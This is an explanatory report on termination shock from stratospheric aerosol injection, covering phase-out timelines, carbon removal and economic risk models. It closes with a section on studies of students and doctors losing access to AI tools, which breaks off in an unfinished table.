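Nobody has run an SAI programme, so there is no record from which to calculate how often one would stop. Estimates for the disasters that might stop one are not much help. Tang and Kemp cite figures from 0.46% to 20.3% for the chance of a large solar storm over about a decade. If that chance stayed constant, the probability of at least one storm during a 40-year programme would be from 2% to 60%. They also cite a modelled risk of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia of 0.9% a year, which comes to about 30% over 40 years.

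None of these figures is the probability of a termination shock, which also depends on how much warming SAI was masking at the time, how many fleets survived, and whether anyone chose to restart them. These factors are not independent, because a war that destroyed aircraft would also make governments less willing to cooperate. The yearly chance of interruption that economists use in their models is an assumption rather than a measured rate.

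The evidence supports Parker and Irvine's view that a local problem, such as an attack, an earthquake or a recession in one country, would be unlikely to cause a shock, provided that the spare fleets exist and can work independently. The evidence gives much less reason for confidence about a global catastrophe or a long confrontation between powerful states. Parker and Irvine conclude that a resilient system is possible, but they caution that people might not build one. A government could save money every year by letting a spare fleet decay, and nobody would notice until the main fleet stopped.

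## Ending a programme gradually

There are two ways to end SAI safely. Operators could cut the injections a little each year while greenhouse gases stay high, so that the masked warming arrives slowly. The world would still end up about as hot as after a sudden halt. Alternatively, governments could first remove carbon dioxide from the air, which reduces the masked warming itself, and operators could cut the injections as the need for cooling falls. This can bring back the earlier temperature, but for a large programme it takes much longer than a slow withdrawal alone.

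### Letting the warming in slowly

Suppose that the operators of the programme masking 3 W/m² reduce their injections steadily and reach zero after P years. If the deep ocean's temperature stays fixed, unmasking the full 3 W/m² warms the surface by 1.61 °C. Once the withdrawal is well under way, the surface therefore warms at a rate of

$$\frac{1.61\ \text{°C}}{P}\ \text{per year}$$

For a 50-year phase-out (P = 50), the warming rate is 0.032 °C a year, or 0.32 °C per decade. Surface temperature lags changes in the injections by about five years, because the haze takes about one year to thin and the upper ocean takes about four to respond. This delay makes little difference to a 50-year phase-out, but in a short one, much of the warming comes after injections end.

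| Length of phase-out | Added warming when injections reach zero | Warming in the fastest ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.50 °C | 1.35 °C |
| 10 years | 0.89 °C | 1.18 °C |
| 25 years | 1.30 °C | 0.64 °C |
| 50 years | 1.45 °C | 0.32 °C |

A sudden halt adds 1.44 °C of warming in the first ten years, so a five-year phase-out is hardly an improvement. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) models a steady five-year withdrawal and classes it as a rapid cessation, which seems right. Even a ten-year phase-out helps only modestly.

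A species could survive a 50-year phase-out but not a 25-year one. The plant in the earlier example can spread 4 km a year. In the 25-year phase-out, its band of suitable climate moves nearly 10 km a year and leaves it behind. In the 50-year phase-out, the band moves just under 5 km a year, and the plant falls behind slowly enough that part of its population is still inside the band when the fast warming ends.

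These rates cover only the fast response. Including deep-ocean warming raises the warming in the last decade of the 50-year phase-out to about 0.35 °C. If continuing emissions were also warming the world by 0.2 °C per decade, the total for that decade would be about 0.55 °C. In the simulations behind *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, the planet kept gaining heat every year while SAI held the surface temperature steady, and some of that stored heat would also add to later surface warming.

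There is no sharp line between a fast phase-out and a slow shock. *Solar geoengineering* (McSweeney, 2018), a news article about Parker and Irvine's paper, quotes the climate scientist Ben Kravitz asking where that line lies. In Parker and Irvine's example, as McSweeney reports it, temperatures rise by 0.2 °C per decade over 50 years, or 1 °C in all. In the 3 W/m² example, a phase-out that limited warming to 0.1 °C per decade would take about 160 years if only the fast response is counted, and roughly 220 years if the deep ocean is included.

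### Using SAI only to slow the warming

Operators can also plan the phase-out from the start. In *Solar geoengineering to limit the rate of temperature change*, MacMartin, Caldeira and Keith (2014) proposed using SAI to slow warming rather than stop it altogether. Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the world by 0.3 °C per decade for 50 years and then stabilise, for a total of 1.5 °C. If SAI limits the rate to 0.1 °C per decade, the world has warmed by 0.5 °C after 50 years and the programme is masking the other 1 °C. The operators then reduce the cooling by 0.1 °C each decade, and the programme ends after another 100 years.

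In one set of simulations, cutting the peak rate of warming from about 0.3 to 0.1 °C per decade took 160 years of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) on a moderate emissions path, and nearly twice as long on a higher one. The researchers also showed in a climate model that operators could keep to such a limit by adjusting the injections in response to the measured temperature, and suggested the same method for phasing out other programmes.

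This plan needs no carbon removal, and it ends under any emissions path that eventually stabilises the temperature. It does not return the climate to its earlier state, because it only delays the full warming.

### Removing the carbon dioxide first

The warming that SAI masks depends roughly on how much carbon dioxide has built up in the air since SAI began, so removing carbon dioxide reduces it. The IPCC's central estimate is 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, so undoing 0.1 °C means removing about 220 billion tonnes. *The deployment length of solar radiation modification* (Baur, Nauels and colleagues, 2023) uses a range of climate responses that puts the amount between about 170 and 270 billion tonnes.

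People now emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. The table shows how long removal would take at different rates if some emissions continued.

| Removal, billion tonnes a year | Emissions, billion tonnes a year | Time to undo 0.1 °C | Time to undo 0.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 11 years | 56 years |
| 15 | 0 | 15 years | 74 years |
| 15 | 5 | 22 years | 111 years |
| 15 | 10 | 44 years | 222 years |
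| 15 | 15 | Never | Never |
| 15 | 40 | Masked warming grows by 0.1 °C every 9 years | The same |

The 40-year programme that ends up masking 1.5 °C would require removing about 3,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 15 billion tonnes a year, this would take 220 years, even with no emissions at all. Removing carbon dioxide at that rate would also require a very large industry. *The Geoengineering Put* cites a survey of experts whose median forecast, assuming strong climate policy, was that machines would capture 1.69 billion tonnes a year from the air in 2050.

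Removing carbon dioxide from the air lowers the amount there by less than the amount removed. MacMartin, Ricke and Keith (2018) point out in *Solar geoengineering as part of an overall strategy* that the oceans and living things absorb about half of what people emit, and that these processes reverse when the concentration falls. A drop of 1 ppm means 7.8 billion tonnes less in the air, but might require removing about 15 billion. The table roughly accounts for this because the IPCC's ratio compares temperature with total emissions, not with the amount left in the air.

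### Shaving a peak

Advocates of temporary SAI most often have peak shaving in mind. In this plan, SAI holds the temperature at a threshold, such as 1.5 °C, that greenhouse gases would otherwise push it past. The programme ends once emission cuts, followed by carbon removal, have brought the underlying warming back below that threshold.

Hornigold and Allen (2021), in *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies*, worked out how long this would take. In their simplest case, emissions start falling the moment the temperature crosses the threshold, fall at a constant rate to zero, and go on falling at that rate into net removal. Warming follows total emissions, so without SAI the temperature would trace a symmetrical hump. Let R be the warming rate at the crossing, D the time spent above the threshold and T the height of the peak. The warming rate falls steadily from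 R to zero over the first half of the episode, so its average is R/2 and

$$T = \frac{R}{2}\times\frac{D}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D = \frac{4T}{R}$$

At 0.25 °C per decade, lowering a peak of 2 °C to 1.5 °C takes 80 years, while a peak of 0.2 °C takes 32 years.

The symmetry is an optimistic assumption, because it requires removal to grow as large as emissions once were. If emissions start at 40 billion tonnes a year and fall by 1 billion each year, they reach zero after 40 years. By then, people have emitted another 800 billion tonnes and caused 0.36 °C of extra warming. If removal can grow to 40 billion tonnes a year, the whole episode lasts 80 years. If removal can't exceed 15 billion, it lasts about 100 years, and with a limit of 5 billion it lasts about 200. The potential shock is greatest when net emissions reach zero and the emissions problem appears to be solved, because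 SAI is then at its maximum.

Hornigold and Allen ran 5,000 combinations of emission cuts, limits on carbon dioxide removal and start dates through a simple climate model. Programmes that shaved more than half a degree off peak warming generally lasted about a century, and more than 80 years even under the most favourable assumptions. With removal limited to 2 or 3 billion tonnes a year, a programme of that size could not be completed within 450 years. Programmes could end sooner if the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide, because less would have to be removed for each degree of cooling.

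They consider their estimates conservative, partly because their formula assumes that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide cools the planet as much as emitting it warmed it. In a simulation they cite, in which carbon dioxide quadrupled and then fell, the effect per tonne was 7% smaller on the way down. One of their tables mistakenly gives 333 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide as the median amount to remove for 0.5 °C. The figure fits only if it means tonnes of carbon, which is equivalent to about 1,220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

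Baur and colleagues reached similar conclusions from a much larger set of possible futures. They combined 355 emissions scenarios, all consistent with governments' pledges for 2030, with 600 versions of a simple climate model, and used solar geoengineering to hold warming at 1.5 °C. In about 5% of the runs it was never needed, while in 15% it lasted more than 470 years. Wherever emissions policy stayed as ambitious as it is now, deployment lasted more than 100 years, even with the most favourable climate response. They conclude that nobody could know at the start how long a programme would last, because that depends on future emission cuts, carbon removal technology and the climate's response.

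### Why a breakthrough may not be enough

In *The Geoengineering Put*, the economists Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue examine how much a cheap way of removing carbon dioxide would help to end a programme safely. SAI in their model starts when carbon dioxide reaches 512 ppm and holds warming at 2 °C. They define a safe landing as a return to 512 ppm, with emissions no larger than removal, before anything terminates the programme. They assume a 0.5% chance of termination each year and no restart afterwards. In the model, a breakthrough immediately provides 15 billion tonnes of removal a year at no running cost, which lowers the concentration by 1.92 ppm a year.

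Suppose that the concentration is 650 ppm when the breakthrough comes. The world then has to get rid of 138 ppm, which takes 72 years even if all emissions stop that day. The chance that the programme survives 72 years is

$$e^{-0.005\times 72} \approx 0.70$$

so the odds of a safe landing can't be better than about 70%.

The odds of a safe landing are worse in the full model. Starting from 650 ppm, they are 47% with no breakthrough yet, 54% with cheap removal, and 64% with both cheap removal and cheap fusion power. Any missing technology may still arrive later. Removal alone helps so little because it lowers the carbon tax, which the model sets equal to the harm done by one more tonne of emissions. As removal lowers the concentration, a termination would do less damage, so the tax falls. Fossil fuel use then rises until, near 644 ppm, new emissions cancel the removal. The concentration stays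 near that level unless fusion displaces the fossil fuels or SAI terminates.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumed chance of termination. If it were 0.1% a year, the ceiling would be 93% instead of 70%. The 72-year estimate doesn't depend on that assumption, but it may be too low because the model leaves out the carbon dioxide that oceans and plants would release. If lowering the concentration by 1 ppm meant removing 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, as MacMartin and colleagues suggest it might, the drawdown would last 138 years and the ceiling would fall from 70% to 50%.

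### Who would see it through

Most of these phase-outs would take longer than the UN climate convention, signed in 1992, has existed. MacMartin and colleagues accept that even a moderate programme would leave later generations either to maintain it or to live with the consequences of phasing it out, and they list centuries-long governance among the concerns. Keeping to a global agreement on whether and how to use SAI might be even harder than reaching one, which Janos Pasztor, a former UN assistant secretary-general, told McSweeney would be a massive undertaking.

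The costs would tempt every government to put off removing carbon dioxide. Masking 0.1 °C costs about $1.8 billion a year, at the 2020 estimate of $18 billion per degree. Removing the carbon dioxide behind that 0.1 °C would cost $22 trillion at $100 a tonne. Removal has other benefits, such as less acidic oceans, but a finance minister looking for savings could always leave the work to a successor. Governments would also be tempted to delay a phase-out without removal, because postponing a year's cut in injections costs little and spares voters some warming.

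The usual reply is to keep the programme small. In *A Temporary, Moderate and Responsive Scenario for Solar Geoengineering*, Keith and MacMartin (2015) proposed offsetting only half of the growth in human forcing, adjusting the amount as evidence came in, and ending at zero. Masking half as much halves the rate of warming during a phase-out of a given length, or lets operators finish in half the time at the same rate. A programme masking 1.5 W/m², for example, could end over 25 years at the same 0.32 °C per decade. A programme masking only a few tenths of a degree would hardly need a phase-out plan.

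A sudden halt also becomes less dangerous as a gradual phase-out proceeds. If the responsible institutions collapsed halfway through the 50-year phase-out, 1.5 W/m² would still be masked, and the halt would add about 0.7 °C over ten years instead of 1.4 °C.

But small programmes do less good, and they aren't necessarily short. Hornigold and Allen found that, on median estimates of climate sensitivity, a programme that finished within a few decades would probably change global temperature by little more than it varies naturally. Offsetting even half of a forcing that keeps growing would eventually take a large programme, so moderation works only alongside emission cuts. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2015) summary of a talk by Keith, he answered the worry that civilisation would become "addicted" to geoengineering by proposing to plan from the outset to shut it down by 2200. The institutions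 running it would still have to last for most of two centuries, though much less would depend on them in any given year.

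## Whether a programme that might be stopped is worth starting

A programme that has to run for a century could fail in any year. To decide whether it is still worth starting, economists estimate the cost of failure from the damage caused by the level of warming, the damage caused by its speed, and the yearly probability that SAI ends for good. Interruptions that end within the restart window don't count as failures.

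### How small yearly risks add up

Suppose that the probability of failure, p, is the same every year. The programme survives n years with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it fails at some point is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At 0.5% a year, the chance of failure over 50 years is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%.

| Yearly probability | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
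| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 98% |

Lowering peak warming by half a degree generally takes about a century of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). To keep the risk of termination below 10% over that century, the operators would have to keep the yearly probability near 0.1%.

The damage from a failure also depends on when it happens, because masked warming grows over time. Economists therefore estimate the damage from a halt in each possible year t and weight it by the probability that the first failure falls in that year, which is (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹p. They add up the weighted damages, include the case in which SAI never fails, and compare the total with the damage without SAI. They also discount future damage, counting a dollar of harm in 2090 as less than a dollar today.

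### An early test that SAI failed

Goes, Tuana and Keller published an early calculation of this kind in 2011. They adapted DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, so that damage depended on the speed of warming as well as its level. People in the model could either cut emissions along the best path the model could find, or make no cuts and use SAI from 2015 to cancel the forcing from greenhouse gases. SAI either continued for ever or stopped after 50 years. The results are averages over 6,300 combinations of climate sensitivity, climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions.

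The break-even probability of losing SAI is

$$p^* = \frac{U_{\text{continuous}} - U_{\text{cuts}}}{U_{\text{continuous}} - U_{\text{aborted}}}$$

where U is expected welfare. The top line is the advantage of uninterrupted SAI over emission cuts, and the bottom line is the welfare lost if SAI stops. Bickel and Agrawal (2012), in *Reexamining the economics of aerosol geoengineering*, rebuilt the model and found a break-even of about 15%, even if the aerosols did no harm of their own. Spread over 50 years, that is roughly 0.3% a year.

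They then changed those choices and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If people responded to the halt by starting to cut emissions in 2065, the break-even rose from 15% to 89%. When SAI was compared with no emission cuts instead of ideal ones, it passed over almost the whole range tested. A smaller programme of 1 W/m² alongside emission cuts passed even if everyone knew it would be aborted, provided that damage from the aerosols themselves was below 0.7% of world output for a forcing equal in size to that from doubled carbon dioxide.

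In this model, a programme certain to fail can still be worth starting, because 50 years of avoided damage come first and the harm from the shock is brief. Damage peaks at slightly more than 6% of world output after the halt and soon falls back to the level it would have reached without SAI. Cutting emissions after a halt would do almost nothing about the shock itself, so the benefit behind the 89% figure comes from avoiding further warming later on. Bickel and Agrawal say they are not arguing for deployment, and their results mainly show how much the case for SAI depends on the alternative to it and on whether a shock leaves lasting damage.

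### A price for fast warming

Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, assume that it does leave lasting damage. With their central values, the percentage of world output lost in a given year is approximately

$$0.4\,T^2 + \omega \times 0.31\,T^4$$

where T is warming since pre-industrial times in °C. The first term is ordinary climate damage. The second is a catastrophe, such as the collapse of a major ocean current, and ω is the probability that fast warming has triggered one:

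$$\omega = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(r/0.015\,-\,8)}}$$

Here r is the fastest rate of warming so far, in °C a year, so the risk stays high for the rest of the century even after warming slows. The rate treated as safe is 0.015 °C a year. The table applies the formula to a world at 3 °C.

| Fastest warming so far | Multiple of the safe rate | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss of output at 3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
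| 0.03 °C a year | 2 | Almost 0% | 3.6% |
| 0.09 °C a year | 6 | 2% | 4.0% |
| 0.12 °C a year | 8 | 50% | 16.1% |
| 0.15 °C a year | 10 | 98% | 28.2% |

Halting the programme that masks 3 W/m² causes warming of about 0.15 °C a year over the first decade, as in the last row. The world has warmed slightly faster than the "safe" rate since 1975, but the formula adds almost nothing for this small excess.

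Estrada and colleagues call the calibration speculative, and the formula is flawed at high temperatures because it puts no upper limit on losses. If a catastrophe is certain, the loss passes 100% of world output at about 4.2 °C, which the highest-emission scenario exceeds by 2100. The largest losses in the paper are therefore best read as "ruinous" rather than as amounts of money.

The paper's dollar amounts are also easy to misread because they are in billions, with a space to mark the thousands. "US$868 387.66 billion" is about $868 trillion. That is the discounted damage up to 2100 with very high emissions and no SAI, or almost nine years of world output at $100 trillion a year. In the same scenario, a programme that started in 2020 and never failed would lower the damage to $393 trillion. If it failed in 2030 and the masked warming returned over eight years, the damage would be $1,001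 trillion, 15% more than with no SAI. If it failed in 2050 and the warming returned over 15 years, the damage would be $3,698 trillion, more than four times as much as with no SAI. The later failure is worse, even though the warming returns over a longer period, because 1.5 °C returns instead of 0.6 °C.

### How much risk each emissions path can bear

Estrada and colleagues repeated the calculation for yearly failure probabilities from 0 to 10% and for return times from 1 to 20 years. In each case, SAI held the temperature to a moderate path.

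| Emission cuts begin | Warming masked in 2100 | Where SAI lowers expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.13 °C | Below about 0.5% a year, or up to 4.5% if the warming returns over 20 years |
| 2050 | 1.6 °C | Mostly where the return takes more than 13 years |
| 2040 | 1.05 °C | Mostly where the return takes more than 8 to 10 years |
| 2030 | 0.39 °C | Most combinations, unless the return takes less than 5 years |

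If emissions are cut early, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) can still be worthwhile even with a 10% chance of failure each year. That was the highest probability tested, so it should not be taken as a safety limit.

A return over 15 or 20 years is possible only if somebody keeps some of the aircraft flying, so it is a phase-out, though much faster than the 50-year one described earlier.

Without emission cuts, a moderately reliable programme can be more dangerous than a very unreliable one. The expected loss is greatest when the probability of failure is about 3% a year, and is smaller at 10%. At 10%, a programme will probably end within its first decade or so, while it is masking little warming, and at 0.5% it may well last the century. A halt would do great damage between years 31 and 80, and the chance that the first failure falls in that period is 19% at 0.5% a year, 31% at 3% and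 only 4% at 10%.

The amount of cooling matters at least as much as reliability. For a fixed 0.3 °C of cooling, SAI made matters worse in 10% of the tested combinations when emission cuts began in 2030, and in 26% without cuts. For 2 °C of cooling, the figures were 59% and 96%. These percentages depend on the range of values tested, so they are mainly useful for comparison with each other.

In *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher*, Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia University, told Luhn that the study's contribution was to show that solar geoengineering "is riskier than it looks at first glance". He also wanted more research on the trade-offs, because emissions and climate damage are both still rising.

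### The governance paradox

Estrada and colleagues think high failure probabilities are realistic because of what they call the governance paradox. Running SAI safely for decades takes strong international cooperation, but governments would turn to SAI after failing to cut emissions, and that failure would be a sign that cooperation was weak. Worsening climate disasters would probably weaken it further.

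In Estrada and colleagues' model, the failure probability doesn't fall as the potential damage grows. Governments have taken more care as the stakes rose with aviation and nuclear power, but Estrada and colleagues argue that those are mature technologies in stable institutions. They add that a world able to govern SAI safely would probably have solved the emissions problem already and wouldn't need SAI.

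That last step goes too far. In their own runs with emission cuts from 2030 and a 15-year ending, SAI still adds $77 trillion to $122 trillion to the benefits of the cuts alone. One capable state could also keep SAI going by continuing the flights, whereas cutting global emissions requires nearly every large economy to bear a cost. The paradox is more convincing about the end of a programme, because a slow phase-out with carbon removal needs the same expensive, patient cooperation as cutting emissions.

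### Masked warming as a debt

In *The Geoengineering Put*, Hartzmark and Shue compare SAI to a put option, a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price however far the market falls. SAI would similarly limit climate damage by capping the temperature however much carbon dioxide builds up. They call the warming that SAI masks "ecological debt" and describe a termination shock as a default on it. The debt comparison is slightly off, because a borrower who defaults may escape part of the debt, whereas halting SAI brings back all the masked warming.

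As in the safe-landing estimates, SAI is assumed to have a 0.5% chance of ending for good each year. A halt brings back the masked warming and permanently cuts the world's productivity by 1% at 600 ppm, 5.4% at 700 ppm and 12.5% at 800 ppm.

Welfare is still higher with SAI. Measured from today, the gain is equivalent to 0.015% more consumption, or about $15 billion a year if world output is $100 trillion. Measured from the start of SAI, it is 0.19%. Today's figure is so small partly because deployment is far off and a breakthrough in clean energy or carbon removal often comes first.

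The model's constants show roughly why SAI is the better choice, and when it stops being so. At a discount rate of 2%, permanently losing 12.5% of output is as bad as losing 6.25 years of output now, so a 0.5% chance of that loss costs 3.1% of a year's output. Hartzmark and Shue also assume that people strongly dislike large losses, which raises the cost to about 5.5%. The last two columns of the table compare this cost with the damage SAI avoids in the same year.

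| Carbon dioxide | Masked warming | Permanent loss if SAI fails | Cost of one year's risk | Climate damage avoided that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 ppm | 0.5 °C | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 700 ppm | 1.0 °C | 5.4% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 800 ppm | 1.5 °C | 12.5% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

By this rough estimate, the costs and benefits balance near 800 ppm. In the full model from *The Geoengineering Put*, which accounts for future emissions and new technology, the ranking reverses at 831 ppm, when SAI would be masking about 1.6 °C of warming.

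Beyond that point, people in a world running SAI are worse off than people in a world with the same carbon dioxide that never used it. But if they halted SAI, they would get that other world's temperature and also lose about 15% of their productivity. So they could reasonably wish that nobody had started the programme and still want to keep it going.

The ranking can also reverse much earlier if programmes are fragile and shocks do more harm at moderate levels of masking. Hartzmark and Shue tested an average programme life of 25 years, or a 4% chance of failure each year, with a loss curve that nearly triples the damage at 600 ppm. In this case, SAI lowered welfare by 0.006% measured from today and by 0.073% measured from the start of deployment.

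### Why the two studies disagree

| Assumption | Estrada and colleagues | *The Geoengineering Put* |
|---|---|---|
| World without SAI | No emission cuts, or cuts from 2030, 2040 or 2050 | A carbon tax equal to the harm from each tonne |
| Start of SAI | 2020 | When carbon dioxide reaches 512 ppm |
| Temperature goal | A moderate, still rising path | 2 °C |
| Yearly probability of failure | 0 to 10% | 0.5%, with other values as checks |
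| Return of masked warming | Over 1 to 20 years | At once |
| Ordinary damage at 3 °C | 3.6% of output | 5.1% of output |
| Extra loss if 1 °C returns within five years and takes the world to 3 °C | 25% of output | 4.9% of productivity |
| Duration of the extra loss | Rest of the century | Permanent |
| Restart after failure | Never | Never |
| New technology | None beyond the emissions scenarios | Cheap fusion and carbon removal, after 40 and 50 years on average |

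The two studies differ most in the damage they assign to the shock, which Estrada and colleagues put about five times as high for the same event. Several of the other rows can't explain the disagreement, because both studies rule out a restart, both make the damage last, and their figures for ordinary warming are fairly close.

*The Geoengineering Put* assumes a carbon tax set at the full harm from each tonne and two likely breakthroughs. That world resembles the scenario with cuts from 2030 more than the one with no cuts, and SAI does well in both. But the results diverge when climate policy is weaker. Estrada and colleagues find that SAI becomes harder to justify as emission cuts are delayed. In *The Geoengineering Put*, halving the carbon tax raises the gain from SAI from 0.015% to 0.038%, and ruling out both breakthroughs raises it to 0.22%. The gain grows because a hotter world benefits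 more from cooling, while the risk is fixed at 0.5% and the shock is milder. If the governance paradox is right, that risk should rise as climate policy weakens, because governments that fail to tax carbon would also be worse at keeping SAI going.

Nobody has measured the economic damage from a termination shock, so both studies' figures for it are guesses. Hartzmark and Shue say existing evidence gives reason to expect extra losses but no estimate of their size. The two studies agree more closely on how much warming is worth masking. In both, masking a few tenths of a degree is usually worth the risk, while masking much more than 1.5 °C is worth it only under favourable assumptions.

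### What it costs to close off a choice

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land, a decision that could not be undone. People who wait can still build later, but if they build and then learn that the land was valuable, they cannot get it back. The chance to decide later with better information therefore has value, which economists call the option value of waiting. A decision to build now should take the loss of that value into account.

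For SAI, the argument depends on the difference between halting a programme and undoing it. Suppose that in 20 years people will learn whether large-scale SAI is safe or harmful, and that both are equally likely. The numbers below are invented units of benefit.

| Choice | First 20 years | Later, if SAI is safe | Later, if SAI is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | +4 | +20 | −12 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | +20 | 0 |

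Starting now is worth 4 + 10 − 6 = 8, and waiting is worth 10. The −12 is the harm from the less bad option, whether stopping or carrying on. If halting SAI harmlessly restored the earlier state, that entry would be zero and starting now would be worth 14. Waiting is better here only because halting the programme doesn't undo it. An analyst who ignored what people would learn in the meantime would value waiting at only 4, since starting in 20 years whatever they learned has an expected value of (20 − 12)/2. The difference of 6 is the option value.

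Waiting can also have permanent consequences. If 20 more years of unchecked warming destroyed part of an ice sheet, and that loss lowered the value of waiting by 3 units to 7, starting now would be the better choice. Goes, Tuana and Keller argued that using SAI in place of emission cuts unjustly passes risk to later generations. Bickel and Agrawal reply that deciding against SAI also passes on a risk, that of crossing a climate tipping point. Estrada and colleagues cite a study of 57 climate models in which six of ten parts of the climate system already showed abrupt shifts at 1.5 °C. Only one of the two choices was irreversible in Arrow and Fisher's case, whereas both are to some degree with SAI, so their argument cannot settle whether to start until somebody estimates how much each choice would limit later options.

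The argument also assumes that people learn while they wait, which happens only if somebody does the research. *Uncertain Remedies to Fight Uncertain Consequences* (Meier and Traeger, 2026) examines how the prospect of learning changes the case for SAI. Meier and Traeger note that benefits tend to be large in models without uncertainty, but that these results depend heavily on how much damage SAI itself is assumed to cause.

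Starting small would only partly avoid the dilemma. A programme that masks 0.1 °C could be abandoned with little harm, so it would leave most later choices open, and its operators could learn from running it. Hartzmark and Shue leave this kind of learning out of their model and say that it could favour a gradual start. But the climatic effects of such a small programme would be hard to distinguish from ordinary weather. People would have to judge it on weak evidence, or enlarge it to get better evidence and accept that stopping would then do more harm.

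## What has happened when AI systems were withdrawn

Nobody has halted a large SAI programme, but people have lost access to AI systems several times since 2023, sometimes within hours. Researchers have also taken AI away in schools, online experiments and hospitals to see how people manage without it. After a withdrawal, people may work as well as they did before they had the AI, or worse. They may also switch to another system, in which case nobody finds out how well they would have managed without one.

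### Use and dependence

A company can count how many people use its AI system, but it can't tell how many depend on it until the system is gone. Someone depends on a system to the extent that they would do a task worse, or not at all, if it were gone and nothing replaced it.

The number of people who have access to an AI model, or use it, doesn't measure how many depend on it. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, described Claude Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the model was three days old, so hardly anyone can have come to depend on it. Anthropic also announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, would provide Claude to 50,000 employees, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them would struggle without it. In January, OpenAI (2026), the maker of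 ChatGPT, reported that only 0.1% of users still chose an older model, GPT-4o, each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and protests by GPT-4o's users had already led the company to bring the model back once.

Measuring dependence also requires a baseline. Suppose a student scores 50 on a maths test, then practises for a term with a chatbot. She then scores 90 on a test with its help and 55 on an equally hard test without it. A classmate who also started at 50 practises alone and scores 65. Losing the chatbot lowers the student's score by 35 points. Of these, 25 come from the help she no longer has, and the other 10 come from having practised with the chatbot instead of alone. She is slightly better at maths than when she started, but below the no-deployment path.

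A before-and-after study compares people with their earlier state, while a randomised experiment compares them with people who never had the AI. The second group gives a good estimate of what would have happened if the AI had not been deployed.

### Students who lost their chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which took place in a Turkish high school. For maths practice, some students used a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, others used a tutoring version with instructions designed to protect their learning, and a control group used neither. According to an early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, nearly a thousand students took part, and the sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in three grades.

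During practice, students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the control group, which had no AI, and those with the tutoring version did 127% better. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. Those who had used the tutoring version largely avoided this drop, but they no longer did better than the control group.

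The 17% is a shortfall relative to classmates who had no chatbot, the equivalent of the no-deployment path. The students may have learned something from the sessions, but less than those classmates did, so the figure doesn't show that they forgot maths they already knew. Bastani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to students using the chatbot as a crutch.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after much less exposure. In their first experiment, 354 Americans worked on 15 fraction problems online. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12. It already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. People who had used it solved 57% of those three, compared with 74%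 in the control group, and skipped more problems.

Much of that gap may have arisen because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone with the assistant could pass this test without being able to do fractions. The final analysis left out 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so weak participants were more likely to remain in the AI group.

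Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment with 667 people, using a short test before anyone had the AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, with 71% solved in the AI group and 77% in the control group. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The results varied with how people said they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Problems solved without AI | Problems skipped |
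|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is harmless. People who ignored the assistant did 12 points better than the control group, which can hardly be due to an assistant they never used. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had similar scores on the easy first test. The same self-selection could explain some of the poor results among people who asked for answers.

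The randomized comparison of 71% with 77% doesn't have this problem, so the assistant probably did cause a small loss. It is less clear that participants lost skill. They got the same pay regardless of how well they did, and some may have stopped trying when a convenient tool disappeared. The test came straight after a session of about 15 minutes, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

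### Doctors who lost their detection software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything on the live video that looks like a polyp. Doctors who come to rely on the marks might search less carefully without them.

A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found signs of this. It compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four centres did without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

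According to the review, the study was not randomised. The season, the mix of patients or some other trend might explain part of the drop. The doctors were also still using the software in other examinations, so the result shows how well current users work without AI, which may differ from how they would work some months after losing it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an actual withdrawal. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

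| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
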